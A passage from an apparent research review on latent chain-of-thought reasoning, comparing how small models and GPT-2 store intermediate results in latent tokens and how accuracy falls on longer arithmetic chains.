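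The models may also store results differently. In two-step problems, the small model keeps the same result readable at all six latent tokens, whereas *Scratchpad Thinking* found that GPT-2 alternates between storage and computation. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that GPT-2's latent tokens on GSM8K form two separate groups, and that successive changes tend to reverse direction. Adding SIM-CoT's step targets made the groups tighter, but there were still only two. These measurements describe the geometry of the vectors, not which values they hold, but they give no sign that step targets create a separate region for each step.

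Other evidence suggests that the difficulty with long chains isn't limited to tiny models. *SCOPE* (2026) tested latent feedback in a pretrained model with 135 million parameters, using repeated operations on a hidden vector, such as rearranging its entries. Beyond two steps, accuracy was between 1% and 6%. The method tested wasn't CODI, and the task may have been hard for any method, since converting the intermediate values to a discrete form raised accuracy to only 10–15%. On GSM8k, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found complete traces much less often in five-step problems than in two-step ones. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that most studies of continuous thought use small models and extends its own tests to 8 billion parameters, but larger models still need to be tested on chains where the history can't be dropped.

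Liang and Pan suggest that ordinary language may resemble the composite moduli, because different histories often lead to the same conclusion. This seems doubtful for school arithmetic. Adding 5 or doubling a number is reversible, so an error in an early result normally carries through to the answer. Word problems are easier than the artificial chains because they are short and can often be solved another way, such as by computing 8×3 instead of 8+16. A longer problem with no such alternative would be closer to the prime case, where CODI did worst.
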